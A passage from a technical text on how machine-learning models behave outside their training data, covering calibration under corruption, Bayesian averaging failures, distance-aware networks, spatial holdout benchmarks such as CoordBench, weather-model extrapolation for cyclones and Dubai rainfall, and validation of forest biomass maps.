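The neural tangent kernel shows how much this matters. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the angle between two random directions is within about two degrees of 90 in 95 per cent of cases. Suppose that all n training inputs have the same length and are at right angles to one another, and that a new input of that length is at right angles to all of them. For the one-hidden-layer ReLU network, the kernel between any two of these inputs is 0.159 times its value at zero angle. The formula g(x)ᵀT⁻¹y then gives an average prediction of

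ȳ × 0.159n / (0.841 + 0.159n),

where ȳ is the average training label. For n = 100 this is 0.95ȳ, and for n = 1,000 it is 0.995ȳ. The wide network therefore predicts almost exactly the optimal constant for squared error, although this network has no biases at all. Real images are not all at right angles, so the calculation only illustrates the tendency. Ziomek and colleagues make a related point, that in very high dimensions the tangent kernel of a ReLU network is nearly constant unless the inputs are very long.

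If we make the same new input ten times as long, the prediction becomes ten times as large, or 9.5ȳ for n = 100. High dimension therefore does not stop predictions from growing along a ray. The drift appears when unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data in direction but not in size.

When a network has few inputs, its output usually grows outside the training range, but not always. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks on x², and 14 diverged on both sides. In the fifteenth, every input weight was positive, so all the units switched off to the left and the output returned to a constant. They consider this drift to a constant more dangerous in some ways than divergence, because a plausible middling value is less likely to raise suspicion than an absurd one.

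### Dropout and ensembles as corruption rises

Even when a network's predictions change as its inputs drift, its confidence may not match its accuracy. In 2019, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a network is 90 per cent confident on a group of images and right on 70 per cent of them, the gap is 20 points.

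The table gives this error in percentage points. The median is over all corrupted versions of the test set, and a quarter of those versions had errors above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
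| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling, which chooses its constant on uncorrupted images, lost much of its benefit under strong corruption. Dropout did about as well as the ensemble on typical versions of CIFAR-10 but much worse on the hardest ones. Most of the ensemble's gain came from the first five networks. Ovadia and colleagues also found that doubling the filters in a single network did not help, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone.

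A well-calibrated method can still predict poorly in other ways. The Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, penalises vague or inaccurate predictions as well as poor calibration. On ImageNet, dropout's median Brier score was 0.754, worse than the ordinary network's 0.733, while the ensemble scored 0.667. The ranking of methods also changed with the data. On rotated and shifted digits, a Bayesian network with independent Gaussian weights did best, but that method was hard to train on larger problems. On records of advertising clicks, dropout did better than the ensemble once Ovadia and colleagues scrambled more than 60 per cent of the categories.

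The methods did worse on inputs from classes absent in training. Networks trained to recognise ten groups of bacteria also received DNA sequences from 60 other groups. Even the best method was right on fewer than 65 per cent of the sequences for which its confidence was at least 90 per cent.

### Engineering data beyond the training range

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measures interval coverage on problems with few inputs, where networks tend to extrapolate linearly. It uses seven datasets and three levels of shift. The mildest level is an ordinary random split. Under soft shift, the test data cover the same range as the training data but cluster at one end. Under hard shift, the test data go beyond the training range in five datasets, for example to concrete older than 28 days.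 In the other two, the test data come from a different regime, such as winter readings from an air-quality sensor after training on autumn readings.

The table gives the average percentage coverage of nominal 95 per cent intervals and their average width as a share of the target's full range.

| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width under hard shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
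| Gaussian process | 93 | 87 | 70 | 0.56 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96 | 93 | 65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96 | 91 | 60 | 0.41 |
| Bayesian network, independent weights | 96 | 90 | 54 | 0.29 |

Under hard shift, the Gaussian process's intervals contained the true value most often, but they spanned more than half the range of the target. On the five datasets that left the training range, average coverage across 11 methods was only 46 per cent. A score combining interval width and misses did not reliably separate the methods, so the ensemble's lead on photographs does not carry over to these tests.

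The Gaussian process's results depended strongly on its kernel. On data from ship turbines at high speed, the intervals from a squared-exponential kernel covered every point but were twice as wide as the whole range of the target. Matérn kernels, which fitted the training data better, gave 80 per cent coverage with narrower intervals. On the heating needs of buildings, switching to Matérn kernels raised coverage from 8 to 48 per cent. Heating demand in these data rises with window area, and the test buildings had more glass than any in training. Their average demand was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. The ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5, while the Gaussian process reverted towards its prior mean and predicted 21.9.

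More careful tuning did not help under hard shift. Gains on held-out training data had a rank correlation of 0.33 with gains on the random split and 0.40 with gains under soft shift, but only 0.04 with gains under hard shift.

The ensemble's intervals were too narrow overall, but they tended to be wider where the errors were larger. The median rank correlation between interval width and error across datasets was 0.65. Measurements from the new region could correct the scale of the intervals. Another method, a form of conformal prediction, sets its intervals from errors on held-out data and gives extra weight to examples that resemble the new input. It abstains when too few examples are similar, as it did on 98 per cent of the points in the five extrapolation datasets.

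### Where Bayesian averaging does worse than one network

Dropout's failures in earlier sections came partly from poor approximation, but more exact Bayesian inference can also do much worse than a single trained network under shift. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow sampling method that served as a reference earlier. On uncorrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian average was more than five percentage points more accurate than a single network. On heavily pixelated ones, it was 44 per cent accurate and the single network 69 per cent.

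They trace the problem to directions in which the training inputs never vary. In the MNIST digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, with value zero, so the weights on those pixels have no effect on the training predictions. The posterior for these weights is therefore the same as their prior, and each sampled network has random weights on those pixels. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the same weights to zero, since they only add to the penalty.

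The difference appears when a corruption brightens those pixels. Suppose 200 of them change from 0 to 0.5 and the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.1. The input to every hidden unit then changes by a random amount with standard deviation √(200 × 0.25 × 0.01) = 0.71. Because the ReLU is not linear, these changes do not cancel when we average over samples. The single network multiplies the same pixels by zero, so brightening them does not affect its output.

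Izmailov and colleagues proved the same for any direction in which the training data are constant, including fixed combinations of pixels. For convolutional networks, the result applies to small image patches. This fits the pattern of failures. Noise, which breaks these regularities, hurt the Bayesian networks most, while rotation and shifting mostly preserve them.

An ensemble avoids the problem because each member is an ordinary trained network, and dropout avoids it because it modifies ordinary training. This protection comes mainly from weight decay, without which the weights on the black pixels stay at their random starting values. Gaussian process regression usually avoids the problem too, because its average prediction is the same as its single most probable one. Uncertainty about an unseen direction widens the error bar but does not change the mean.

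One proposed remedy is a prior with a small variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. It made Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles on many kinds of image corruption, although a single network remained better on photographs with altered contrast. But if a network ignores a direction, its predictions can't show that an input is unusual in that direction. Suppose none of the training sites for a soil map has permafrost. A single network with weight decay will treat frozen ground like unfrozen ground, and so will every member of an ensemble. A Bayesian average with the usual prior may predict worse there, but the disagreement among its samples reflects the missing data.

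### Building distance into the network

A more direct approach is to put a Gaussian process on top of the network, so that its error bar depends on distance from the training data in feature space. Ovadia and colleagues tried this on the last layer and saw no improvement over their other last-layer methods. One possible reason is feature collapse. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs isn't trained to distinguish lorries from either, so it may map a lorry to the same features as a training image of a cat. The Gaussian process then assigns the lorry almost no uncertainty, as it would for the cat.

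Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, tried to prevent this with a method called SNGP. They show that when nothing is known about unfamiliar inputs, the best worst-case prediction is a weighted average of the network's prediction and an even split over the classes. The weight on the network's prediction is the probability that the input belongs to the training domain, and the even split gets the rest. For two classes, if the network gives 95 per cent to one of them but the input has only a 20 per cent chance of being familiar, the best prediction for that class is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59. A model therefore needs some measure of how far an input is from the training data.

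Their formal definition of that distance is flawed because it uses the average squared distance to all the training points, which equals the squared distance to the centre of the data plus a constant. For the circle of training points with radius 3 in the first section, this gives 9 at the empty centre and 18 at every training point, so a model that followed the definition exactly would be most certain at the centre, where it has no data. The method itself uses a squared-exponential kernel on the features, which does not have this problem.

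SNGP replaces an ordinary network's output layer with a Gaussian process approximated by random cosine features, so one pass gives both a prediction and a variance. Cosines stay between −1 and 1, so the scores can't grow without limit. SNGP also applies spectral normalisation to the hidden layers, which caps how much each weight matrix can stretch any vector. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input. If the correction changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, with α below 1, the layer multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α, so different inputs stay distinct and the distance between them grows by a limited amount.

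This guarantee is loose for deep networks. With α = 0.5, ten layers can shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58-fold. With α = 0.1, the range narrows to between 0.35 and 2.6 times the original distance, but each layer can then change its input less. The guarantee also can't hold for every image if the features have fewer dimensions than the input, because any continuous map into fewer dimensions sends some different inputs to the same point. It could still hold for natural images if they occupy a much smaller set, but adding noise moves an image off that set.

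In the 2020 tests, on photographs and on customers' requests to a chatbot, SNGP was competitive with ensembles in accuracy, calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs, and better than other single-network methods. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on SNGP, describes the method's confidence as combining distance from the decision boundary with distance from the training data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, credits SNGP with strong calibration and lists underestimating uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs as a drawback of dropout.

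Researchers can also train the network and the Gaussian process together by maximising the marginal likelihood, an approach called deep kernel learning. The marginal likelihood guards against overfitting when there are only a handful of kernel settings to fit, but a network has thousands or millions of weights. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk pointed out in 2021 that once the overall scale of the kernel is also fitted, the term that rewards a close fit equals −n/2 for n training points. Training can then improve the objective only by reducing the complexity penalty, which falls when the kernel makes the training points strongly correlated, whether or not they should be. They found that the resulting model can overfit more than an ordinary network.

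In an extreme case, the network learns to map each of 100 training inputs to its own target, and the Gaussian process is a straight line through the origin in that single feature. With targets whose average square is 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a prior slope variance of 1, the posterior variance of the slope is 1/(1 + 100/0.01), or about 0.0001. The predicted function value at any new input that the network maps to 1 then has a standard deviation of 0.01, however different that input is from the training data.

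For satellite images, a constraint on distances should raise the uncertainty over a crop or rock type that looks unlike anything in the training scenes. It should also raise uncertainty when haze, a different season or a lower sun changes the pixel values but not the ground.

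## Predicting for regions left out of training

Haze or a lower sun changes the data a network receives about a place, but mapmakers often face a more basic problem because nobody has measured the quantity they want anywhere nearby. Surveys of soil, income or disease are dense in a few countries and sparse in most others, and people who fit models to them usually want predictions for the sparse areas too. Such a model's apparent accuracy depends heavily on which measurements its makers hold out for testing.

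### Hiding points and hiding territory

Nearby places tend to be alike, which geographers call spatial autocorrelation. Suppose the correlation between soil carbon at two sites d kilometres apart is exp(−d/100), and a Gaussian process predicts each hidden site from the nearest measured site alone, as in the one-point example. The share of the variation that the process explains, R², is then the square of the correlation between the two sites.

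| Distance to the nearest measured site (km) | 5 | 25 | 100 | 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R² | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

This model has no information about climate, rock or vegetation, but it scores 0.90 when the hidden sites are 5 kilometres from measured ones. Its score falls close to zero when they are 300 kilometres away.

The usual test divides the sites at random into, say, five groups, called folds, and the model predicts each fold after training on the other four. Where sites are dense, nearly every held-out site has a close neighbour in the training data, so the test measures how well the model interpolates. In a regional holdout, the tester holds out whole blocks of territory, so most held-out sites have no close neighbour in the training data and the model has to extrapolate spatially. Researchers disagree about which test is better suited to evaluating a finished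 map.

Inverse-distance weighting is a good baseline for both deep networks and Gaussian processes because it involves no learning. It averages the nearest measurements, weighting each by one divided by its distance. If a site 10 kilometres away has the value 20 and a site 40 kilometres away has the value 30, the prediction is 22. If the same two sites are 1,000 and 1,030 kilometres away, the weights are nearly equal and the prediction is 24.9, almost the plain average. A learned model that can't beat this baseline hasn't improved on the assumption that nearby sites have similar values.

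### CoordBench

Corley, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran both kinds of test on a benchmark called CoordBench. It has 52 datasets with 78 quantities to predict, including household income, rates of illness, temperature, soil acidity and land cover. The models receive only a latitude and a longitude. Each starts with a coordinate encoder, a network already trained to turn a location into a list of numbers, or features, that reflect what satellite images, photographs, climate records or wildlife sightings show there. Corley and colleagues kept each encoder fixed and fitted a linear formula from its features to the measured values.

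For the regional holdouts, the researchers cut the globe into cells of latitude and longitude and divided the cells among five groups. Ten degrees of latitude is about 1,100 kilometres. The table gives R² averaged over the regression datasets. A negative R² means that the predictions were worse than predicting the average of the held-out values everywhere.

| Method | Random folds | 2° blocks | 10° blocks | 40° blocks |
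| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse-distance weighting | 0.675 | 0.435 | 0.187 | −0.053 |
| Climplicit (climate records) | 0.590 | 0.435 | 0.190 | −0.086 |
| GeoCLIP (photographs) | 0.543 | 0.463 | 0.303 | 0.151 |
| SLED (satellite images) | 0.557 | 0.375 | 0.057 | −0.394 |
| MIND, first 64 features | 0.504 | 0.447 | 0.309 | 0.128 |
| MIND, all 3,072 features | 0.642 | 0.492 | 0.280 | 0.019 |
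| MIND, with extra penalty on fine features | 0.643 | 0.508 | 0.356 | 0.184 |

Under random folds, 93 per cent of the held-out points lay within 25 kilometres of a training point, and inverse-distance weighting beat every encoder. With 10-degree blocks, 94 per cent of the held-out points lay more than 25 kilometres from any training point. Inverse-distance weighting then lost most of its accuracy, and the best encoder explained about twice as much of the variation as it did. With 40-degree blocks, even that encoder explained little of the variation.

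The ranking of the encoders also changed. Someone who chose between SLED and GeoCLIP using random folds would pick SLED, which scored slightly better, but its predictions would be far worse than GeoCLIP's on a continent without measurements.

Scores also differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. With 40-degree blocks, the best encoder still had an R² of 0.638 on environmental quantities such as temperature and soil carbon, but no encoder scored above 0.038 on socioeconomic quantities such as income and housing.

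### Why smooth features travel further

Corley and colleagues designed their own encoder, MIND, so that a user can choose how much local detail to keep. They trained it to reproduce the features of four existing models. The training objective required the first 64 features to do this as well as they could on their own, then the first 128, and so on up to all 3,072. After training, the early features varied gradually across continents, and the later ones added regional and local detail.

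The semivariance is half the average squared difference between the features at two places a given distance apart. It reached half its long-range value at about 790 kilometres for the first 64 features and 200 kilometres for the full set. These distances play much the same role as a length-scale. If similarity halved over each such distance, two places 25 kilometres apart would have a similarity of 0.98 for the first 64 features and 0.92 for the full set. At 1,000 kilometres, the similarities would be 0.42 and 0.03. A measurement 1,000 kilometres away would therefore still affect a prediction made from the first 64 features, but would have little effect on one made from the full set.

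Fine features can also make predictions worse in regions left out of training. Suppose one is high over the Po valley in Italy and, by chance, over a plain on another continent where nobody has recorded incomes. Incomes in the Po valley are high, so the linear formula gives the feature a positive weight and predicts high incomes on the other plain. The feature improves the fit near the measured sites, so it helps under random folds. A feature that varies slowly cannot be high over one valley alone, so its weight has to reflect differences in income between large areas.

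Dropping the later features loses whatever useful information they contain. Corley and colleagues also tried keeping them all and penalising them more. MIND's features fall into seven consecutive groups, numbered c = 0 to 6, and the fitting procedure adds a penalty of

α γᶜ β²

for each feature's weight β. With γ = 10, a weight in the last group costs a million times as much as an equal weight in the first.

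This has a direct reading in terms of Gaussian processes. Like weight decay, the penalty acts as a Gaussian prior on the weights, so the fitted formula is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with, up to a constant, the kernel

k(x, x′) = Σᵢ γ^(−c(i)) zᵢ(x) zᵢ(x′),

where zᵢ(x) is the i-th feature at location x and c(i) is its group. Raising γ removes the fine features from the kernel and so lengthens the distance over which two places count as similar. Corley and colleagues chose γ separately for each quantity by hiding further blocks within the training territory. Unlike the marginal likelihood, this procedure judges a kernel by how well it predicts across gaps, but it needs measurements in several separate regions.

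The evidence that smoothness is responsible is decent but incomplete. Shuffling the order of MIND's features removed the benefit of the penalty, so the ordering matters. But an identical network trained without the ordering, whose characteristic distance was only about 230 kilometres, scored 0.338 with 10-degree blocks. That is better than the first 64 features of MIND, which are much smoother, and close to the full method's 0.356. Smoothness as measured by the semivariance therefore can't alone determine how far an encoder's features transfer.

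### Limits of the benchmark

The regional holdouts hide the measured values in a region, but the encoders had already learned from data covering the whole globe. For a hidden block in Africa, an encoder's features still reflect African photographs, satellite images or climate. One of the four models that MIND learned to imitate was Climplicit, and the environmental targets include temperature and rainfall, so part of the high environmental score may come from information about the hidden regions. The test is realistic for a mapmaker who has global imagery and few ground measurements, but it does not measure how a model would perform in a place absent from all its data.

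Blocks measured in degrees differ in size too, because ten degrees of longitude span about 1,100 kilometres at the equator and half that at 60 degrees north. Corley and colleagues left no empty strip around the blocks either, so places near a block's edge may be close to training sites. At the equator, 40 per cent of the area of a square block 2 degrees wide lies within 25 kilometres of the edge, compared with 9 per cent for a block 10 degrees wide.

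To measure distance in kilometres, they ran another experiment with the same test points, deleting every training point within a given radius of any of them. For comparison, they deleted the same number of training points at random.

| Radius cleared (km) | Median distance to nearest training point (km) | GeoCLIP | MIND with penalty | MIND with penalty, random deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
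| 0 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 42 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 194 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 632 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Removing the training points near the test points reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. With all training points within 100 kilometres of a test point removed, the best encoder no longer beat inverse-distance weighting, and both had an R² of about 0.106. Because the test points were scattered everywhere, this removed most of the dense clusters of training points, whereas the 10-degree blocks leave about four fifths of the territory intact.

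The averages also make the least stable encoders look better than they are, because Corley and colleagues counted any R² below −1 as −1 so that a few very poor scores would not dominate the mean. Inverse-distance weighting never scored below −1. With 40-degree blocks, SINR, an encoder trained on wildlife sightings, did so in 10.5 per cent of cases, and MIND with the penalty did so in 1.3 per cent. In addition, 43 of the 78 quantities come from the United States, so the benchmark provides the least evidence about the regions with the fewest measurements.

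### Rain and temperature in unseen regions

Weather researchers meet the same problem in downscaling, the task of turning a coarse weather map into a detailed one. They can train a network only where detailed records exist, but users would like to apply it where those records are missing. *RainShift* (Harder, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on up to 12 regions of the Global North and tested them on six other regions, including the Amazon Basin, West Africa and the Tibetan Plateau. The networks learned to predict detailed satellite estimates of rainfall from coarse rainfall and other fields in ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather.

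Almost all the networks improved on interpolating the coarse map, typically by 30 to 50 per cent on a score that compares the predicted distribution of rainfall with what fell. They usually did worse than networks trained on the target region itself, by up to 30 per cent with the smallest training area and up to 17 per cent with the largest. Elsewhere in the paper, Harder and colleagues put the largest shortfall at 37 per cent.

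Adding training regions clearly helped in the Amazon, West Africa, Melanesia and Cape Horn, but it did not reliably help in the Horn of Africa or on the Tibetan Plateau. The choice of region mattered more than the choice between the two best types of network. One weaker network, trained only on western North America, became numerically unstable on the Tibetan Plateau, which is much drier.

Quantile mapping, a simple adjustment to the inputs, fixed that failure and improved the results in nearly all regions. It replaces each rainfall value in the new region with the value of the same rank in the training region. If 90 per cent of the input values on the plateau are below 2 millimetres and 90 per cent in the training region are below 10, an input of 2 becomes 10. The adjustment needs only the coarse map of the new region, which is available everywhere. It moves the inputs back into the range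 of the training data, but it can't correct for differences between regions in how coarse rainfall relates to detailed rainfall.

The regions in RainShift differ in climate, terrain and much else at once. Blunn, Bull Green and colleagues (2026) held climate roughly constant in *Spatial Transferability of Machine Learning Downscaling Under Varying Surface and Orographic Conditions* by working within the Paris region. Their network turned simulated air temperature on a 2.2-kilometre grid into temperature on a 300-metre grid. They divided the area into 25 square patches, each 24 kilometres wide, and kept five for testing.

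After training on a single patch, the network had an average error of 0.417 degrees Celsius on the test patches, slightly worse than the coarse simulation's 0.408. With about five training patches, the error fell to 0.387. Adding the test patches to the training data did not reduce it further, so within this region the network did not need examples from the places it predicted.

This success depended on having detailed maps of elevation, buildings and water among the inputs. When Blunn and colleagues removed these maps and trained on one patch, the network's predictions for the other patches showed the course of the Seine from the training patch. The network had learned which positions in the square were warmer or cooler, a pattern that applied only to the training patch.

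They also tested inputs outside the training range. After training on the three flattest patches, the network still added useful fine detail on slopes steeper than any in its training data. On those slopes, its error on features smaller than 2.2 kilometres was 0.109 degrees, against 0.131 for the coarse simulation. But a network trained on the three lowest patches predicted temperatures that were too warm on patches about 70 metres higher on average. At 6.5 degrees per kilometre, a 70-metre rise cools the air by 0.45 degrees, although the coarse input already contains part of that cooling. Replacing one of the low training patches with the highest patch in the area reduced the error. The warm error resembles the earlier example of the summit above the highest weather station, on a much smaller scale.

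### Measuring how far apart two regions are

If models transfer well between some regions but not others, it would help to know which before collecting labels. The obvious guide is geographic distance. *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) compared it with distances in feature space, using optimal transport to turn distances between single sites into a distance between whole regions.

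Optimal transport pairs the sites of one region with those of another to minimise the total distance between partners. Suppose one region has two sites with 400 and 600 millimetres of rain a year, and another has two sites with 500 and 900. Pairing 400 with 500 and 600 with 900 gives an average difference of 200 millimetres. The other pairing gives 300, so the distance between the regions is 200. Real sites have hundreds of features, and the method may split one site's weight among several partners.

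For each pair of countries or regions, Zhang and colleagues trained one classifier on the first and another on the second, and tested both on the second. They then measured how closely the relative loss of accuracy followed each kind of distance. The table gives the strength of the rank correlation, where 1 means that the distance perfectly ordered the pairs by loss of accuracy.

| Distance between sites | Flickr photographs | Flickr captions | Satellite images | Photographs of objects |
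| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kilometres on the ground | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Features of the image or text | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| GeoCLIP features of the location | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Image or text features and GeoCLIP | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Distance in kilometres was the weakest predictor in three of the four datasets. On captions, it was marginally better than the text features. GeoCLIP needs only coordinates, so a mapmaker could estimate the risk of transferring a model to a country before gathering any data there. GeoCLIP's training on Flickr photographs may explain part of its success on the Flickr data, but it also did best on satellite images.

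The distances also helped Zhang and colleagues choose training data. When limited to 2,000 photographs, they got better results by drawing them from the countries nearest to the target than from randomly chosen countries. For Brazil, the nearest countries by GeoCLIP distance included Argentina and Colombia, but also France and Portugal.

Even the best correlation, 0.74, leaves many pairs out of order. This may be partly because the distance compares only the inputs. If rock type were not among the features, two regions with the same climate but different rock, like those in the first section, would have a distance of zero, yet a soil model trained on one could still fail on the other. Meyer and Pebesma's area of applicability, which marks where a map's predictors are too far from those of its training sites, also compares inputs and can miss the same failures.

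### A model that moved between cities

Some models perform almost as well in regions left out of training as in the regions they were trained on. *From Symbolic to Geometric* (Chu, Azarijoo and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer questions about points, roads and buildings. A separate encoder converts each object's shape and position into a list of numbers, which the language model receives in place of a name or written coordinates. The questions are about lengths, areas, distances or which of several objects is nearest.

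Chu and colleagues trained one version on Los Angeles and another on Beijing, then tested each on the other city without further training. Each performed nearly as well as the locally trained version on every task except estimating areas, where the Los Angeles model did 46.0 per cent worse in Beijing. The smallest drop in performance was 0.01 per cent. Chu and colleagues attribute the poor result on areas to the encoder, since even a simple network applied directly to its output estimates areas poorly.

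The model succeeds largely because the distance from a point to a road follows from the same geometry in both cities, so a rule learned in one works in the other. No simple rule for income or soil carbon holds everywhere, so a network that predicts them in a new region has to rely on relationships that may be different there.

### Strong cyclones missing from one ocean or from all

Holding out a region usually confounds distance in space with distance in climate, because distant regions tend to have different climates. One experiment on weather forecasts separates the two fairly well. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained 25 copies of FourCastNet, a network that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast several days. They trained five copies on each of five versions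 of the ERA5 records from 1979 to 2015.

| Strong cyclones in the training data | Forecasts of the strongest storms of 2018–2023 |
| --- | --- |
| All kept | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| All kept, but as many other records removed at random as in the next row | About the same |
| Removed throughout the tropics | Far too weak |
| Removed in the western Pacific only | Pacific storms intensified, many to full strength |
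| Removed in the North Atlantic only | Atlantic storms intensified, many to full strength |

Meteorologists measure a cyclone's strength partly by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Sun and colleagues removed records with a tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals, roughly Category 3 and above on the hurricane scale, from the training data and tested the networks on 20 storms that fell below 970, roughly Category 5. Without strong cyclones in training, the forecasts barely went below 980. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the network predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range it was trained on, much as the image networks' predictions moved towards a constant.

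The spread of the forecasts did not reveal the error. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, Sun and colleagues ran the five copies from 51 slightly different starting conditions. The forecast pressures all stayed above 980 hectopascals, although Lee became a Category 5 storm. In the small experiments, disagreement between networks from different random starts widened the interval where data were missing, but here the networks all underestimated the storm. The usual scores for global weather did not reveal the problem either, since the versions trained with and without strong cyclones scored about equally well.

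The versions trained without one ocean's strong cyclones did much better on that ocean's storms. Their training data still included strong cyclones from elsewhere, with similar winds and pressures. So for this task, closeness in feature space mattered more than geographic closeness.

Ground distance still mattered, though, because both versions did worse on the affected ocean than the version with all the data. Sun and colleagues suggest that these two versions had fewer strong storms to learn from. This is plausible for the western Pacific, the source of about half of the removed storms, but less so for the North Atlantic, the source of only about 9 per cent. The network's inputs indirectly indicate location, for example through the shapes of coastlines, so it may have learned to predict that Atlantic storms stay weak.

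The experiment also shows that a single feature can be misleading. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms from outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but these did not help the network predict the missing cyclones. In a tropical cyclone, the wind rises steeply as the pressure falls, while low pressure outside the tropics often comes with light winds. A network that compares whole states of the atmosphere would therefore probably not treat the two kinds of storm as similar, even when their pressures are equal.

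Newer models forecast cyclones well when their training data include strong ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of these models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. This is consistent with the FourCastNet experiment, where the version trained on all the data also forecast the strongest storms fairly well.

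### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai about 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide. The training data of the main AI weather models contained no value above 33 millimetres there. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the cyclone work, reports that one of these models, GraphCast, predicted 55 millimetres five days ahead. In a test limited to Dubai, this would count as successful extrapolation to about 1.7 times the local maximum in the training data.

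Sun and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call translocation. The training data included storms of the same type that had brought as much rain or more to other places between 20 and 50 degrees north. GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai also responds to inputs across much of the globe, so it could have learned from distant storms during training. The evidence is indirect because retraining GraphCast without those storms would have cost too much.

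GraphCast underpredicted the most extreme storms elsewhere. For five storms in 2020–2023 with 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, it predicted peaks of only 30 to 60 millimetres, although the training data contained a similar storm with 126, so having a few comparable examples somewhere in the world was not enough. Part of the shortfall probably occurs because networks tend to learn smooth patterns before fine ones, which blurs sharp peaks of rain. A second model, FuXi, predicted about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead but 44 one day ahead, when the forecast had less time to blur. Both forecasts relied on the same training data, so the rarity of the event can't account for the whole error.

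## Published maps and the checks used on them

Anyone could compare the forecasts for Dubai with the rain that fell there, but makers of environmental maps can rarely check their work this way, because most of a map covers places where nobody has measured the quantity. Users have to rely on the accuracy that the makers report.

### Forest biomass in central Africa

Climate researchers use maps of above-ground biomass, the mass of the trees on each hectare, to estimate how much carbon tropical forests hold. Two widely used maps show opposite regional patterns in central Africa, although both had good reported accuracy. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) suspected the testing method and repeated the usual procedure using inventories of 11.8 million trees in logging concessions across five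 countries. They averaged the plots over squares one kilometre wide, kept the 28,225 squares with reliable data, and trained a model to predict biomass from 9 satellite measurements and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil.

| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 spatial clusters, each up to 150 km across | 0.14 | 77.5 |
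| No model, predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82 |

With whole clusters held out, the model did only slightly better than predicting the average everywhere. The R² of 0.14 overstates its accuracy, because R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and measured values. Measured against the errors from predicting the average, the model accounts for 1 − (77.5/82)², or 11 per cent, of the variation.

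They then tested the model on single squares after deleting the training squares within a chosen radius. R² was about 0.50 with nothing deleted, 0.15 at 50 kilometres and almost zero beyond 100. Biomass is correlated over about 120 kilometres, so the model predicted well only where a nearby measurement would have been enough to estimate biomass.

A model that received only the coordinates of each square did about as well at every radius. Ploton and colleagues also predicted each square's position from its climate and satellite values, with an error of about 25 kilometres. These values therefore roughly identify a square's location, and the biomass model seems to have used them to find neighbouring training squares and repeat their biomass. Ploton and colleagues think the published maps are probably no better than kriging, though not necessarily wrong.

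This probably happened because the predictors contain little information about biomass in dense forest. Satellite images of this kind stop changing with biomass above roughly 100 tonnes per hectare, and the test squares averaged 296. Unfamiliar inputs were not the cause, because Ploton and colleagues discarded any test square whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data.

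The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, but the problem with the test also applies to deep networks. It comes from the spacing of the data and would inflate the scores of any model flexible enough to recognise a location from its predictors. The exact scores would not be the same for a network, which extrapolates differently and might do better or worse than the forest. Linear models overfitted less on the same data.

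Ploton and colleagues found the same pattern in a published global map of nematodes, which are tiny soil worms. Its makers had reported an R² of 0.86 using 73 predictors and random cross-validation folds. A random forest given only coordinates reached 0.8.

### Old-growth forest in the Carpathians

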